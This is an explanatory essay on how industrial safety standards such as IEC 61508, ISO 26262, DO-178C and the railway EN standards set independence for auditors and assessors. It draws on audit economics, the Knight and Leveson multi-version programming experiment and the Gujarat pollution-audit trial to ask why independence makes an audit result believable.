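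The table titles do not show which levels of independence the tables require. If IEC carries over the present levels for assessors and applies them equally to auditors, the auditor of the valve tests for a SIL 3 trip will have to come from at least another department, and for SIL 4 from an independent organisation. Companies that now leave audits to a colleague in the same department would have to reorganise them or hire someone. IEC could also set lower levels for audits within the shared table, and some of those companies could then carry on as before.

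## How do other industries set independence?

The vessel's owner would normally work to IEC 61511 instead of IEC 61508. A carmaker works to ISO 26262, a supplier of railway signals to a family of European standards, and a company that writes aircraft software to DO-178C. All of them require somebody other than the author to check safety-critical work, but they differ on how far removed that person must be. Sometimes the examiner only has to be someone who did not do the work, and sometimes the examiner must also answer to a different manager. None of these standards requires an examiner from a separate company, even at its strictest level.

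### A second pair of eyes

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person who was not in the project design team, whatever the SIL. The other members may be the project's designers, and some probably will be, because the team also needs technical and operating expertise for that particular plant. A note advises companies to consider a second senior person from outside the design team if the assessment team is large, but notes in IEC standards are not binding.

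Suppose five people assess the vessel's trip and four of them designed it. The team satisfies the rule if the fifth is a senior engineer who had no part in the project, even one from the same instrument department. IEC 61508 is stricter because its minimum level of independence applies to everyone who carries out the assessment, so everyone assessing the vessel's hazard analysis would have to come from at least another department.

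The mixed team has an advantage, since designers know which parts of their system gave them trouble. But the outsider may end up alone against four people defending their own work, and the clauses on assessment have no rule for settling a disagreement. This is presumably why the outsider must be senior, as a junior engineer would find it harder to insist that 6.2 bar is wrong.

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires each company to define in its own procedures how independent its auditors must be. The process safety consultancy Primatech reviewed the 2016 edition in *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) and found stricter rules on competence, including periodic assessments of each person, but did not report any change to the rules on independence.

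Aircraft software has a similar idea of independence but applies it more methodically. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets out how the European aviation regulator accepts DO-178C, which is technically a set of objectives for software developers. A developer might have to show, for example, that the code does what its requirements specify. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which in turn depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft. These are the counts from Rapita Systems, a company that sells software testing tools:

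| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Other published counts for the last column are lower by a few but show the same pattern. Moving from level B to level A adds only 2 objectives but requires independence for 12 more. Much of the extra rigour for the most dangerous software therefore comes from independent checking.

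Under DO-178C, independence means that the person who verifies an item did not produce it (Ansys, *What is DO-178C*), so a programmer's immediate colleague would qualify. When the danger is greater, IEC 61508 requires an examiner who is more separate from the project, whereas DO-178C requires the same kind of independent check for more of the work.

The aviation record suggests that this can be enough for some kinds of checking. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements. It attributes the accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. Independence is not the only reason for this record, because developers also review, analyse and test the software thoroughly. The finding fits the vessel example, where a colleague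 who compared the trip's program with its specification would find 6.2 bar in both.

### A separate reporting line

ISO 26262 sorts the hazards of a car's electronics into automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. It requires up to three kinds of check: confirmation reviews of key documents such as the hazard analysis, audits of the processes, and an assessment of whether the car's system achieves functional safety. Each check needs a grade of independence from I0 to I3, and the grade tends to rise with the ASIL. 42HOW's trade article *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* gives the definitions.

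| Grade | Who may carry out the check |
| --- | --- |
| I0 | The check is only advisable, but anyone who does it must not be the author |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

I0 is an odd grade because a company may skip the check, but if it does the check, someone other than the author must do it. At I3, the examiner must be independent of the manager who decides when a car goes into production, because that manager has a lot to lose from a bad verdict.

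ISO 26262 sets levels of independence for auditors as well as assessors, while the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets them only for assessors. For a car function rated ASIL D, the auditor would have to come from another department.

Europe's railway standards divide the checking among several people and give each of them different rules. The European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) publishes them. EN 50126 covers the overall process, EN 50716 covers software and EN 50129 covers signalling electronics. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, has these rules for software:

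- **At every level**, the verifier and the validator must not have managed the requirements, designed the software or written it. The validator must not be the project manager, and neither the validator nor the designers may supervise the other.
- **From SIL 1 upwards**, the company must also have an assessor who is organisationally independent of the whole project team.
- **At SIL 3 and SIL 4**, the validator must not report to the project manager.

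The validator must also agree or disagree with the software's release. In a note, CENELEC explains that the rule for SIL 3 and SIL 4 is meant to stop the project manager from influencing these decisions, though the validator still informs the project manager of them.

For a railway equivalent of the vessel's trip at SIL 2, the validator could work for the project manager, and only the assessor would have to be outside the team. At SIL 3, neither the validator nor the assessor could report to the project manager. The assessor may come from the supplier, the customer or a third party, and either the supplier or the customer may appoint them.

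The rules for signalling electronics are similar. NEN (2018), the Dutch publication of EN 50129, allows one person to be both verifier and validator, provided another competent person reviews the results. The assessor must not belong to the project team or report to the project manager. For the early phases, such as hazard analysis, the standard refers readers to EN 50126.

CENELEC also gives reasons for its independence rules, while the tables in IEC 61508 do not. One aim of the software rules is to make people in different roles less likely to share a misconception or make the same mistake. The other is to protect people who judge safety from pressure by colleagues or superiors, and from considerations of commercial gain. Having a second person check the work serves the first aim, but only a separate reporting line does much to reduce pressure from superiors. Neither removes the commercial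 motive if the assessor works for the supplier.

A new edition of EN 50129 came out in May 2026. The older edition still counts for now as evidence of compliance with EU railway law, according to EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), a catalogue page from Estonia's standards body. The draft text in CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) defines independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". Under this definition, an independent examiner does not share a way of thinking, an employer or a boss with the people being examined.

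### The strictest rule in each standard

The table shows the most that each standard demands of an examiner.

| Standard | Strictest level | Who may examine the work | What this amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61511 (process plants) | One rule for all SILs | A team with at least one senior person from outside the design team | Second pair of eyes |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | Level A | Someone who did not produce the item, for 33 of 71 objectives | Second pair of eyes |
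| EN 50716 and EN 50129 (railways) | SIL 3 and SIL 4 | A validator who does not report to the project manager, and an assessor outside the team | Separate reporting line |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | ASIL D | Someone from another department or organisation | Separate reporting line |
| IEC 61508 (general) | SIL 4 | An organisation with its own management and resources | Separate reporting line, with separate resources |

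The table compares only the rules on independence, so a low position does not mean an industry is careless. Aviation's strictest level requires the least independence in the table, but a regulator also has to approve the aircraft. A process plant may have no outside approval of its trip, so the single senior outsider has more responsibility.

Independence rules can also tighten over time. In 2021, IEC added requirements on independence for software verification and for validation to IEC 62061, its machinery safety standard. The current text, *Safety of machinery* (2026), keeps them.

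Firms usually bring in a separate company for reasons other than the standards' requirements. A small firm may have no one who did not work on the project, or a customer may insist on an outside certificate. CSA Group, a certification company, writes that contracts often make IEC 61508 a prerequisite and that regulators encourage certification. It has an interest in saying so, but the existence of a certification market suggests that many buyers want more than the standards require.

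### Who checks the examiners?

A buyer who relies on an outside examiner needs some way to tell whether that examiner is competent and impartial. The usual solution is accreditation. A national accreditation body examines the companies that inspect and certify, and formally recognises those that meet an international standard. ISO and IEC jointly publish the standards for this, and three of them matter for functional safety:

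| Standard | Whom it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A firm that inspects the installed trip |
| ISO/IEC 17021 | Certifiers of management systems | A firm that certifies the plant's quality management |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A firm that certifies the pressure transmitter |

All three require the examiner to look for and deal with conflicts of interest, which might come from an owner, a shared manager or a contract. The rules on consultancy are stricter. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier must not design, make, install or maintain the products it certifies, or advise its clients on them. Under ISO/IEC 17021, a certifier of management systems must not offer consultancy on such systems at all, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying that client.

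Under these rules, an accredited inspector who notices that the valve test cannot reveal a leak may report the gap but should not design a better test for the vessel's owner. The company would need somebody else for that, so The 61508 Association's *CASS Accredited Certification* suggests hiring a consultant as well as a certifier. This costs more, but it means nobody has to judge their own advice.

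ISO/IEC 17065 contains two further safeguards. The decision to issue a certificate must be made by one of the certifier's own people who took no part in the evaluation. The certifier must also have a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, typically a committee of interested parties such as manufacturers, users and regulators. No single interest may dominate, and the certifier's own staff count as one interest. If the certifier's managers ignore the committee's advice, the committee can take the matter to others, such as the accreditation body. ISO used to require such a committee for certifiers of management systems too, but since 2015 they may consult interested parties in other ways.

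ISO/IEC 17020 is the most flexible of the three. Its 2012 edition recognises three types of inspection body. Type A must be independent of everyone who designs, makes, owns or uses the things it inspects. Type B is a separate part of a company that does such work, and inspects only for that company. Type C may also belong to such a company but can sell inspections to others, as long as it keeps inspection apart from its other work. An in-house safety division could thus gain accreditation as type B, so a reader can't assume that an accredited inspector came from a separate company and has to look for the type on the inspection report.

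National accreditation bodies have no higher accreditation body to examine them, so they examine each other. In a peer evaluation, assessors from several countries visit an accreditation body, check it against the international standard ISO/IEC 17011, and watch its staff at work. If it passes, the other members of the agreement treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. Peers have some reason to be lenient, because their own bodies will be evaluated too, but they also have a reason to be strict, because a careless member would devalue everyone's accreditations.

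### One certificate, followed upwards

The British scheme for Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems (CASS) shows how these checks fit together. According to The CASS Scheme Association, it began soon after the first edition of IEC 61508 as an initiative funded by the UK government and involving regulators and plant operators, among others. Suppose CSA Group Testing UK, which has certified under the scheme using the Sira name, certifies the vessel's pressure transmitter.

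The transmitter's maker gathers evidence, and CSA's assessors then work through the CASS templates, which are essentially structured checklists. The CASS Scheme Association's *The CASS Guide* (2023) explains that each template divides a standard into "targets of evaluation", each covering one subject. The assessor notes which of the maker's documents address the target and comments on the evidence. Safety management, hardware and software have separate templates. The templates are free to download, so the maker knows in advance what the assessors will examine. A buyer can also use them to challenge an assessment by a certifier that does not use CASS.

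Assessors may hold their own credential. The CASS Scheme Association runs an optional register of individuals, and its *Registered FS Assessor scheme manual* (2023) describes an application involving a proposer, a referee and a review panel.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, accredits CSA. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2024) for CSA lists what the company may certify under ISO/IEC 17065, and some of its functional safety entries specify the CASS method. One entry covers software for gas monitoring and similar uses only up to SIL 2, while another covers companies' functional safety processes up to SIL 3. A buyer therefore has to check that the certifier's accreditation covers the specific item on the certificate. CSA may also add standards that it judges technically equivalent to those on the list, under a procedure that it runs itself.

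Accreditation bodies in other countries evaluate UKAS as a peer. So the chain for the transmitter has four links: the maker, CSA, UKAS and its peers.

The links in this chain are less separate than they look. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* lists several makers of safety equipment and CSA's own testing business among the contributors to the software template. An early draft also incorporated feedback from UKAS. People who know the subject have to write the checklist, and the scope for bias is limited because its targets follow the clauses of IEC 61508. But if all the contributors overlooked the same problem, every later link in the chain would probably overlook it too.

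Britain's safety regulator, HSE, kept more distance. Its staff contributed to meetings on the software template, but HSE does not formally endorse it. Its inspectors can still decide that a CASS assessment is not sufficient evidence of safety.

Many certificates have a headline such as "SIL 2 capability", which the CASS guide treats as a provisional indicator, useful for marketing. IEC 61508 does not assign a SIL to a component on its own. The plant's own engineers have to work out from the transmitter's safety manual whether it suits the vessel, which depends on how the transmitter can fail and what the rest of the trip system would then do.

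### Does accreditation check the verdicts?

Accreditation does not guarantee that any single certificate is correct. UKAS mainly examines how a certifier works, including its procedures, records, staff competence and handling of conflicts of interest, and does not repeat every assessment. CSA could have excellent procedures and still certify a transmitter with a software fault. An auditor who examines the vessel's test procedures has the same limitation, but UKAS is one level higher because it examines the certifier.

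The breadth of accreditation makes this worse. CSA's 17-page schedule has only a few entries for functional safety and also covers miners' cap lamps, petrol pump nozzles and water flowmeters. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for use 03* (2018), which refers to ISO/IEC 17020 for the bodies that assess railway safety, proposed that every technical area needed more detailed requirements for assessors' knowledge and competence. If so, general accreditation is not enough to show whether an assessor understands a specific area such as signalling.

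Accreditation bodies check certifiers in two ways. In a witnessed audit, their assessors accompany the certifier's staff on a real job and watch how they reach a verdict. In surveillance, the assessors return at intervals after accreditation is granted and read a sample of the certifier's completed files. UKAS makes accreditation "subject to continuing conformity" with its requirements, so a certifier can lose it.

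Surveillance is much more likely to catch a certifier that makes many mistakes than a single wrong certificate. Suppose that a certifier issues 200 certificates in a year and UKAS reads 10 of the files, chosen at random. If only the transmitter's certificate is wrong, there is a 1 in 20 chance that UKAS will open that file. If 20 of the 200 are wrong, there is about a 2 in 3 chance that the sample includes at least one of them. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that UKAS recognises a wrong verdict when it reads one. That is more likely with CASS files, because an assessor has to record the evidence for each target. A missing entry is therefore easy to spot, but a mistake in the evidence itself is harder to see.

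Witnessed audits go deeper but cover fewer cases, and the staff know that someone is watching. They are also less useful for a product like the transmitter, because much of that assessment is reading documents and there may be little to observe.

The 61508 Association claims fairly little for accreditation. It describes a "possible increased level of rigour" from checking the checkers, and warns that the quality of functional safety certificates can vary. Even so, it gives accreditation more weight as the stakes rise. Its software template describes itself as usable at SIL 3 only under certain conditions, including independent oversight of the certifier, such as UKAS accreditation, and as needing further work for SIL 4. The Association also advises buyers to have competent staff check certificates and safety manuals. For the vessel, that means a plant engineer who did not choose the transmitter.

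## Why does independence make an audit result more believable?

A plant engineer can compare a certificate with the safety manual, but most of the people a failure would harm cannot. Someone who lives next to the vessel may learn that its safety trip passed an assessment, and perhaps who carried it out, but cannot inspect the files or the software. The assessor's independence gives that person a clue to how likely the assessor was to notice a fault, and how likely to report it.

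IEC 61508 does not make this argument. It comes mostly from research on financial auditing and software reliability.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

A verdict is informative only if it could have been different. If an auditor approves every trip, including those set at 6.2 bar instead of 2.6, an approval is no evidence that a trip is set correctly. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. The paper applies the term to particular pieces of work, not to techniques, so the same checklist can be informative when one person uses it but not when another does.

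In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo similarly defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it (quoted in Simunic and Stein, *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, 1986). *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, counts this among the two most cited definitions in the field. This probability is the product of the chance of discovering a breach and the chance of reporting it once discovered, so it is zero for an auditor who finds every breach but reports none, as it is for one who finds none.

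Suppose that 20 of every 100 safety systems have a serious fault, and that two audit firms each find 80% of these faults and raise no false alarms. The first firm reports 95% of the faults it finds. The second depends on its clients' goodwill and reports only 30%.

| For every 100 systems | First auditor | Second auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty systems it finds | 16 | 16 |
| Faulty systems it reports | 15.2 | 4.8 |
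| Faulty systems it passes | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Sound systems it passes | 80 | 80 |
| Share of passed systems with a fault | 5.7% | 16% |

Without an audit, the chance of a fault is 20%. It falls to 5.7% after a pass from the first auditor, but only to 16% after a pass from the second. The auditors' qualifications would not reveal this difference, because their staff are equally good at finding faults.

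If a share p of systems is faulty and an audit catches a share q of them, the share of faulty systems among those that pass is p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p). Simunic and Stein use the same formula for errors in company accounts. They also assume no false alarms, reasoning that an auditor who sees signs of an error will keep testing until it is clear whether the error is real.

The same audit is less reassuring when faults are more common. If half of the 100 systems were faulty, perhaps because the design was new, the first auditor would pass 12 faulty systems and 50 sound ones, so 19% of the passes would be wrong. To bring that back to 5.7%, the auditor would have to catch 94% of the faults instead of 76%. Simunic and Stein conclude that people want a more credible audit when an error is more likely and when it would cost them more. The same reasoning would justify the stricter minimum levels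 of independence that IEC 61508 sets for novel designs and for systems that could cause greater harm.

DeAngelo argued that an auditor might not report a problem in order to protect its future profits. Audit firms bid low to win a client and expect to recover the loss in later years, when they know the client's books and the work is cheaper. A client that threatens to leave therefore puts those profits at risk. DeAngelo also argued that large firms are better able to resist this pressure, because they have more clients to lose if they are caught covering up for one.

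Simunic and Stein doubt parts of this, pointing out that nobody had shown that audits become cheaper with experience of a client. They also argue that concealing a known error is fraud, and that the risk of prison or a lost licence probably outweighs any fee, so auditors may differ little in how often they lie. But they accept that auditors' judgements can vary when it is unclear what counts as an error.

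Functional safety has many such unclear cases. An assessor who would never conceal a limit of 6.2 bar might still decide, under pressure, that the missing leakage test is a minor matter. The example's 30% figure is therefore probably too low for obvious faults but more plausible for debatable ones.

### When the public cannot tell the auditors apart

Now suppose that each auditor examines 100 systems and the public learns only that a system passed, not which auditor passed it. Together the auditors pass 180 systems, 20 of which are faulty, so the public should put the chance of a fault at about 11%. That estimate is too high for the systems the first auditor passed and too low for those the second passed.

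The problem gets worse if companies know more than the public does. Suppose all 40 companies with faulty systems know about the faults and hire the second auditor, while the other 160 choose either auditor. The second auditor passes 30.4 of the faulty systems, so 16% of all passes are now wrong. The first auditor is as strict as ever but has become useless to the public, because nobody can recognise its passes. A company with a sound system has no reason to pay extra for the first auditor.

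Simunic and Stein illustrate the same problem with a buyer who wants half of a company. The share is worth $50,000 if the accounts are right and $40,000 if they are inflated, which the buyer thinks has a 30% chance of being the case. The average value is $47,000, but only owners with inflated accounts would accept that price. The buyer should therefore offer $40,000, which gives owners with honest accounts a reason to pay for an audit that buyers believe.

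Buyers cannot see whether an auditor did the work described, so a description of the audit would not convince them. They rely instead on the auditor's name and reputation. In functional safety, independence rules and the accreditation of certifiers serve a similar purpose by giving buyers a reason to trust the result besides the auditor's own account.

### Auditors who think like the designer

An honest auditor can still miss a fault for the same reason the designer did. If the engineer who wrote the vessel's specification believed that relief valves never clog, an auditor with the same belief would not ask about the shared pipe connection.

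Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, give a formula for this overlap. For two people who each miss a share p of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is p² + ρp(1 − p). The symbol ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The first term, p², is the chance that both miss it if their misses are unrelated. The second term is the extra chance that comes from thinking alike. With p at 0.2, the results for 100 possible faults are:

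| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss a fault | Faults the designer overlooks | Of these, faults the auditor also misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 20 | 12 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 20 |

Most faults in a finished system are ones the designer overlooked. At a correlation of 0.5, an auditor who finds 80% of faults in general finds only 40% of these. At that rate, 13% of the systems that the first auditor in the earlier example passed would be faulty, instead of 5.7%. That is nearly as bad as the 16% for the auditor who does not report most of its findings.

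The best-known evidence that people who work separately make the same mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports renewed interest now that language models have made extra versions cheap. The method depends on the programs failing independently.

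Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

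Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Even programs written at different universities sometimes failed in the same cases. One program from Virginia failed in 323 cases, and a program from Irvine failed in all of them. If their failures had been unrelated, the two would probably not have failed together even once. This was the most extreme pair, though, and more than three-quarters of the pairs across the two universities never failed together.

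About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also shared several faults with others.

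Advocates of N-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for other problems. They claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

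The students were writing programs, not auditing them, so we can't assume that auditors also share misses ten times more often than chance would predict. But the experiment shows that separating people is not enough to make their mistakes unrelated. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this explanation to reviewers, who can miss the same difficult cases even if they have nothing else in common.

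The correlation is also hard to measure where it matters most. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failure for extremely reliable software. The same probably applies to an assessor and a designer, because nobody has a long enough record of the faults both missed.

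### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, where nothing biases the auditor's judgement, from independence in appearance, where informed outsiders would have no good reason to suspect bias. The distinction matters because outsiders cannot directly observe whether the auditor is biased.

In a 1984 case, the U.S. tax authorities wanted the accounting firm Arthur Young's working papers on a client. A lower court had held that the papers should be protected, but the Supreme Court disagreed, partly because secrecy would make the auditor look like the client's advocate. The Court wrote that accurate accounts were not enough, because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

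Not everyone accepts this. The Independence Standards Board, set up in 1997 to write rules for US auditors, argued about it for years. *A Pathology of the Independence Standards Board's Conceptual Framework Project* (Glazer and Jaenicke, 2002), written by the project's directors, reports that the accounting firm KPMG saw reliable accounts as the only purpose of independence and said that appearances could not affect the quality of an audit or the risk of fraud. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, replied that a lack of independence often does its damage in grey areas, where the temptation to see things the client's way is subtle.

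KPMG was right that the neighbours' good opinion of the assessor does not make the vessel safer. But the neighbours have to decide what to believe without seeing the assessor's work. If the assessor is independent but they can't tell, they should believe the 11% from the earlier example when the true figure is 5.7%. If the assessor only looks independent, they will believe 5.7% when the true figure is 16%. The second mistake is more dangerous because it gives them a reason to stop asking questions.

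Whether an auditor appears independent should depend on facts, not public relations. The Independence Standards Board (2001) asked what "well-informed investors and other users" would reasonably conclude about the risk of bias. It also warned that an auditor who follows all the rules may still not be independent. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which applies to chartered accountants in Britain, has a similar test based on a reasonable and informed third party.

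### What each level of IEC 61508 contributes

IEC defines its levels of independence by tasks, managers and resources. Outsiders could in principle check all of these on an organisation chart, so the levels give them evidence of whether an auditor will find and report problems, which they cannot see directly. IEC does not explain the levels in these terms, but it is possible to work out roughly how each one affects finding and reporting.

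| Level | Effect on reporting | Effect on finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent person | Examiners do not have to report their own mistakes, but may have the same manager as the designer | A fresh reader, who may have the same training and habits as the designer |
| Independent department | The designer's manager no longer supervises the examiner | Some chance of a different background |
| Independent organisation | The project's managers no longer control the examiner's staff or budget | The best chance of experience with other designs, but no guarantee |

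The effect on reporting is the more dependable of the two, because each higher level of independence removes someone who could put pressure on the examiner. Some pressure remains even at the top level, because an internal division still belongs to the company and an outside firm wants to be hired again.

Whether independence helps an assessor find faults is mostly a matter of luck. Knight and Leveson's students worked at separate universities, at least as much separation as IEC requires of an independent organisation, and still made the same mistakes. An assessor from an outside firm may have studied the same textbooks as the designer, or even worked for the same company. CENELEC's draft railway standard comes closer to covering such shared backgrounds, because it mentions intellectual ties as well as commercial and management ones.

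Changing the assessor's method may make an audit result more believable than changing the assessor's employer would. For example, an assessor could calculate the vessel's pressure limit from its drawings before reading the specification. An assessor who reads the specification first is more likely to accept its figure of 6.2 bar.

### Do insiders make better examiners?

The most practical objection to independence is that independent auditors may know less about the system they audit. The instrument department knows which valves stick and which alarms people ignore, while an outsider on a two-day visit may never learn this.

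DeAngelo's definition helps to show how serious this is. Suppose an insider finds 95% of the faults, while an outsider finds only 50% but reports 95% of those. The outsider then reports 47.5% of all faults. The insider does better only by reporting more than half of what he or she finds. At the second auditor's reporting rate of 30%, the insider would report only 28.5% of all faults.

So an independent examiner is not always the better choice, and a company with an honest culture might learn more from its own engineers. An insider's work can also make the vessel safer without a public report, because colleagues can fix a fault as soon as they hear about it. But while people outside the company can check the insider's qualifications and experience, they cannot see how many findings the insider kept quiet about, and the company has a reason to overstate the number it reports.

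IEC 61508 reduces the conflict by requiring assessors to be competent as well as independent. The right of access in the 1997 draft also lets an outsider question the engineers who know the vessel best. This helps only if the engineers are willing to talk, and the outsider may not know what to ask.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A deeper objection is that people should trust an audit because of the auditor's competence or the published evidence, and that independence is a poor substitute for either. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust, which is an attitude people choose to take, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or institution they are judging. Trust benefits the people who give it only if it is well placed, so the purpose of an audit is to show who deserves trust and who does not. In O'Neill's view, forms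 of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

This rules out defending independence only because it makes the public feel better, but it does not rule out the argument about finding and reporting. O'Neill lists honesty, reliability, competence and motivation as the things people need evidence about. Independence is evidence about motivation that ordinary people can understand. Someone who cannot read the trip's software can easily see what is wrong with an assessor who reports to the project manager.

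Published evidence is better than independence when readers can check it. If the company published the vessel's hazard analysis and specification, any engineer could notice that the limits differ. But readers still have to believe that the documents are complete, and O'Neill warns that people are often given information they cannot use, such as consent forms that patients sign without understanding. A simple summary such as a school league table is easy to read but hides doubtful assumptions, and so does a certificate headed "SIL 2 capability".

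O'Neill also notes that public trust has generally fallen over the decades in which checks on institutions have increased. She does not claim to know exactly why, but suspects that many checks fail to give non-experts evidence they can use. Functional safety does badly by that standard because the assessor's report usually goes to the company that owns the plant. Even a fully independent verdict gives people living near the vessel no reason to trust the company if they never hear about it.

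## What does the evidence show about independence and trust?

The earlier example imagined two auditors, one who reported 95% of the faults they found and another who reported only 30%. Testing whether real auditors differ like this requires changing who chooses and pays them, then comparing their reports with the truth. Four economists did this with pollution audits in India.

### An experiment with pollution audits

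Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gas, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

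On paper, the scheme was strict. An audit team needed four qualified people and had to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. The auditors also worked for separate companies with their own managers and money, which is roughly what IEC 61508 requires at its highest level of independence.

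Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways:

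1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

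The other 240 plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand that their readings might be checked.

Auditors reported that 93% of the plants that hired their own auditor met the limit for dust in chimney gas, but 59% of the repeat readings at these plants were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors were making up figures that looked legal without looking too good. If the plants had controlled their emissions precisely enough to stay just under the limit, the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

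The table covers all eight pollutants that the researchers compared.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat readings over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings over the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Share of auditors' passes that were wrong | 34% | 8% |

The first two rows follow from the researchers' estimates. The last two are a rough calculation from those estimates, which assumes that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. Emissions also vary from day to day, so some honest readings would differ from the repeat readings.

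The two groups of real auditors were surprisingly similar to the imaginary pair, who caught 76% and 24% of faults. A pass from an auditor hired by the plant was nearly useless as evidence, since it lowered the chance of an excessive reading only from 44% to 34%. A pass from an assigned auditor lowered it from 38.5% to 8%. The researchers estimated that false passes fell by about 80%.

Better auditors do not explain the gap, because it also appears among firms that worked in both groups at the same time (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). These firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the repeat readings, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant because far fewer readings had a repeat.

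### Cleaner plants, and an unanswered question

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

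Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. So honest audits changed what plants did at least partly because the reports went to somebody with power over them. An honest assessment that only the plant's owner reads would not have this effect.

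The experiment does not show that independence alone produced the result, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. With 473 plants, they had too few to test each change separately. Only random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent of the plants. The higher fee covered the cost of an honest audit, and the repeat readings and accuracy pay made it risky to report false results.

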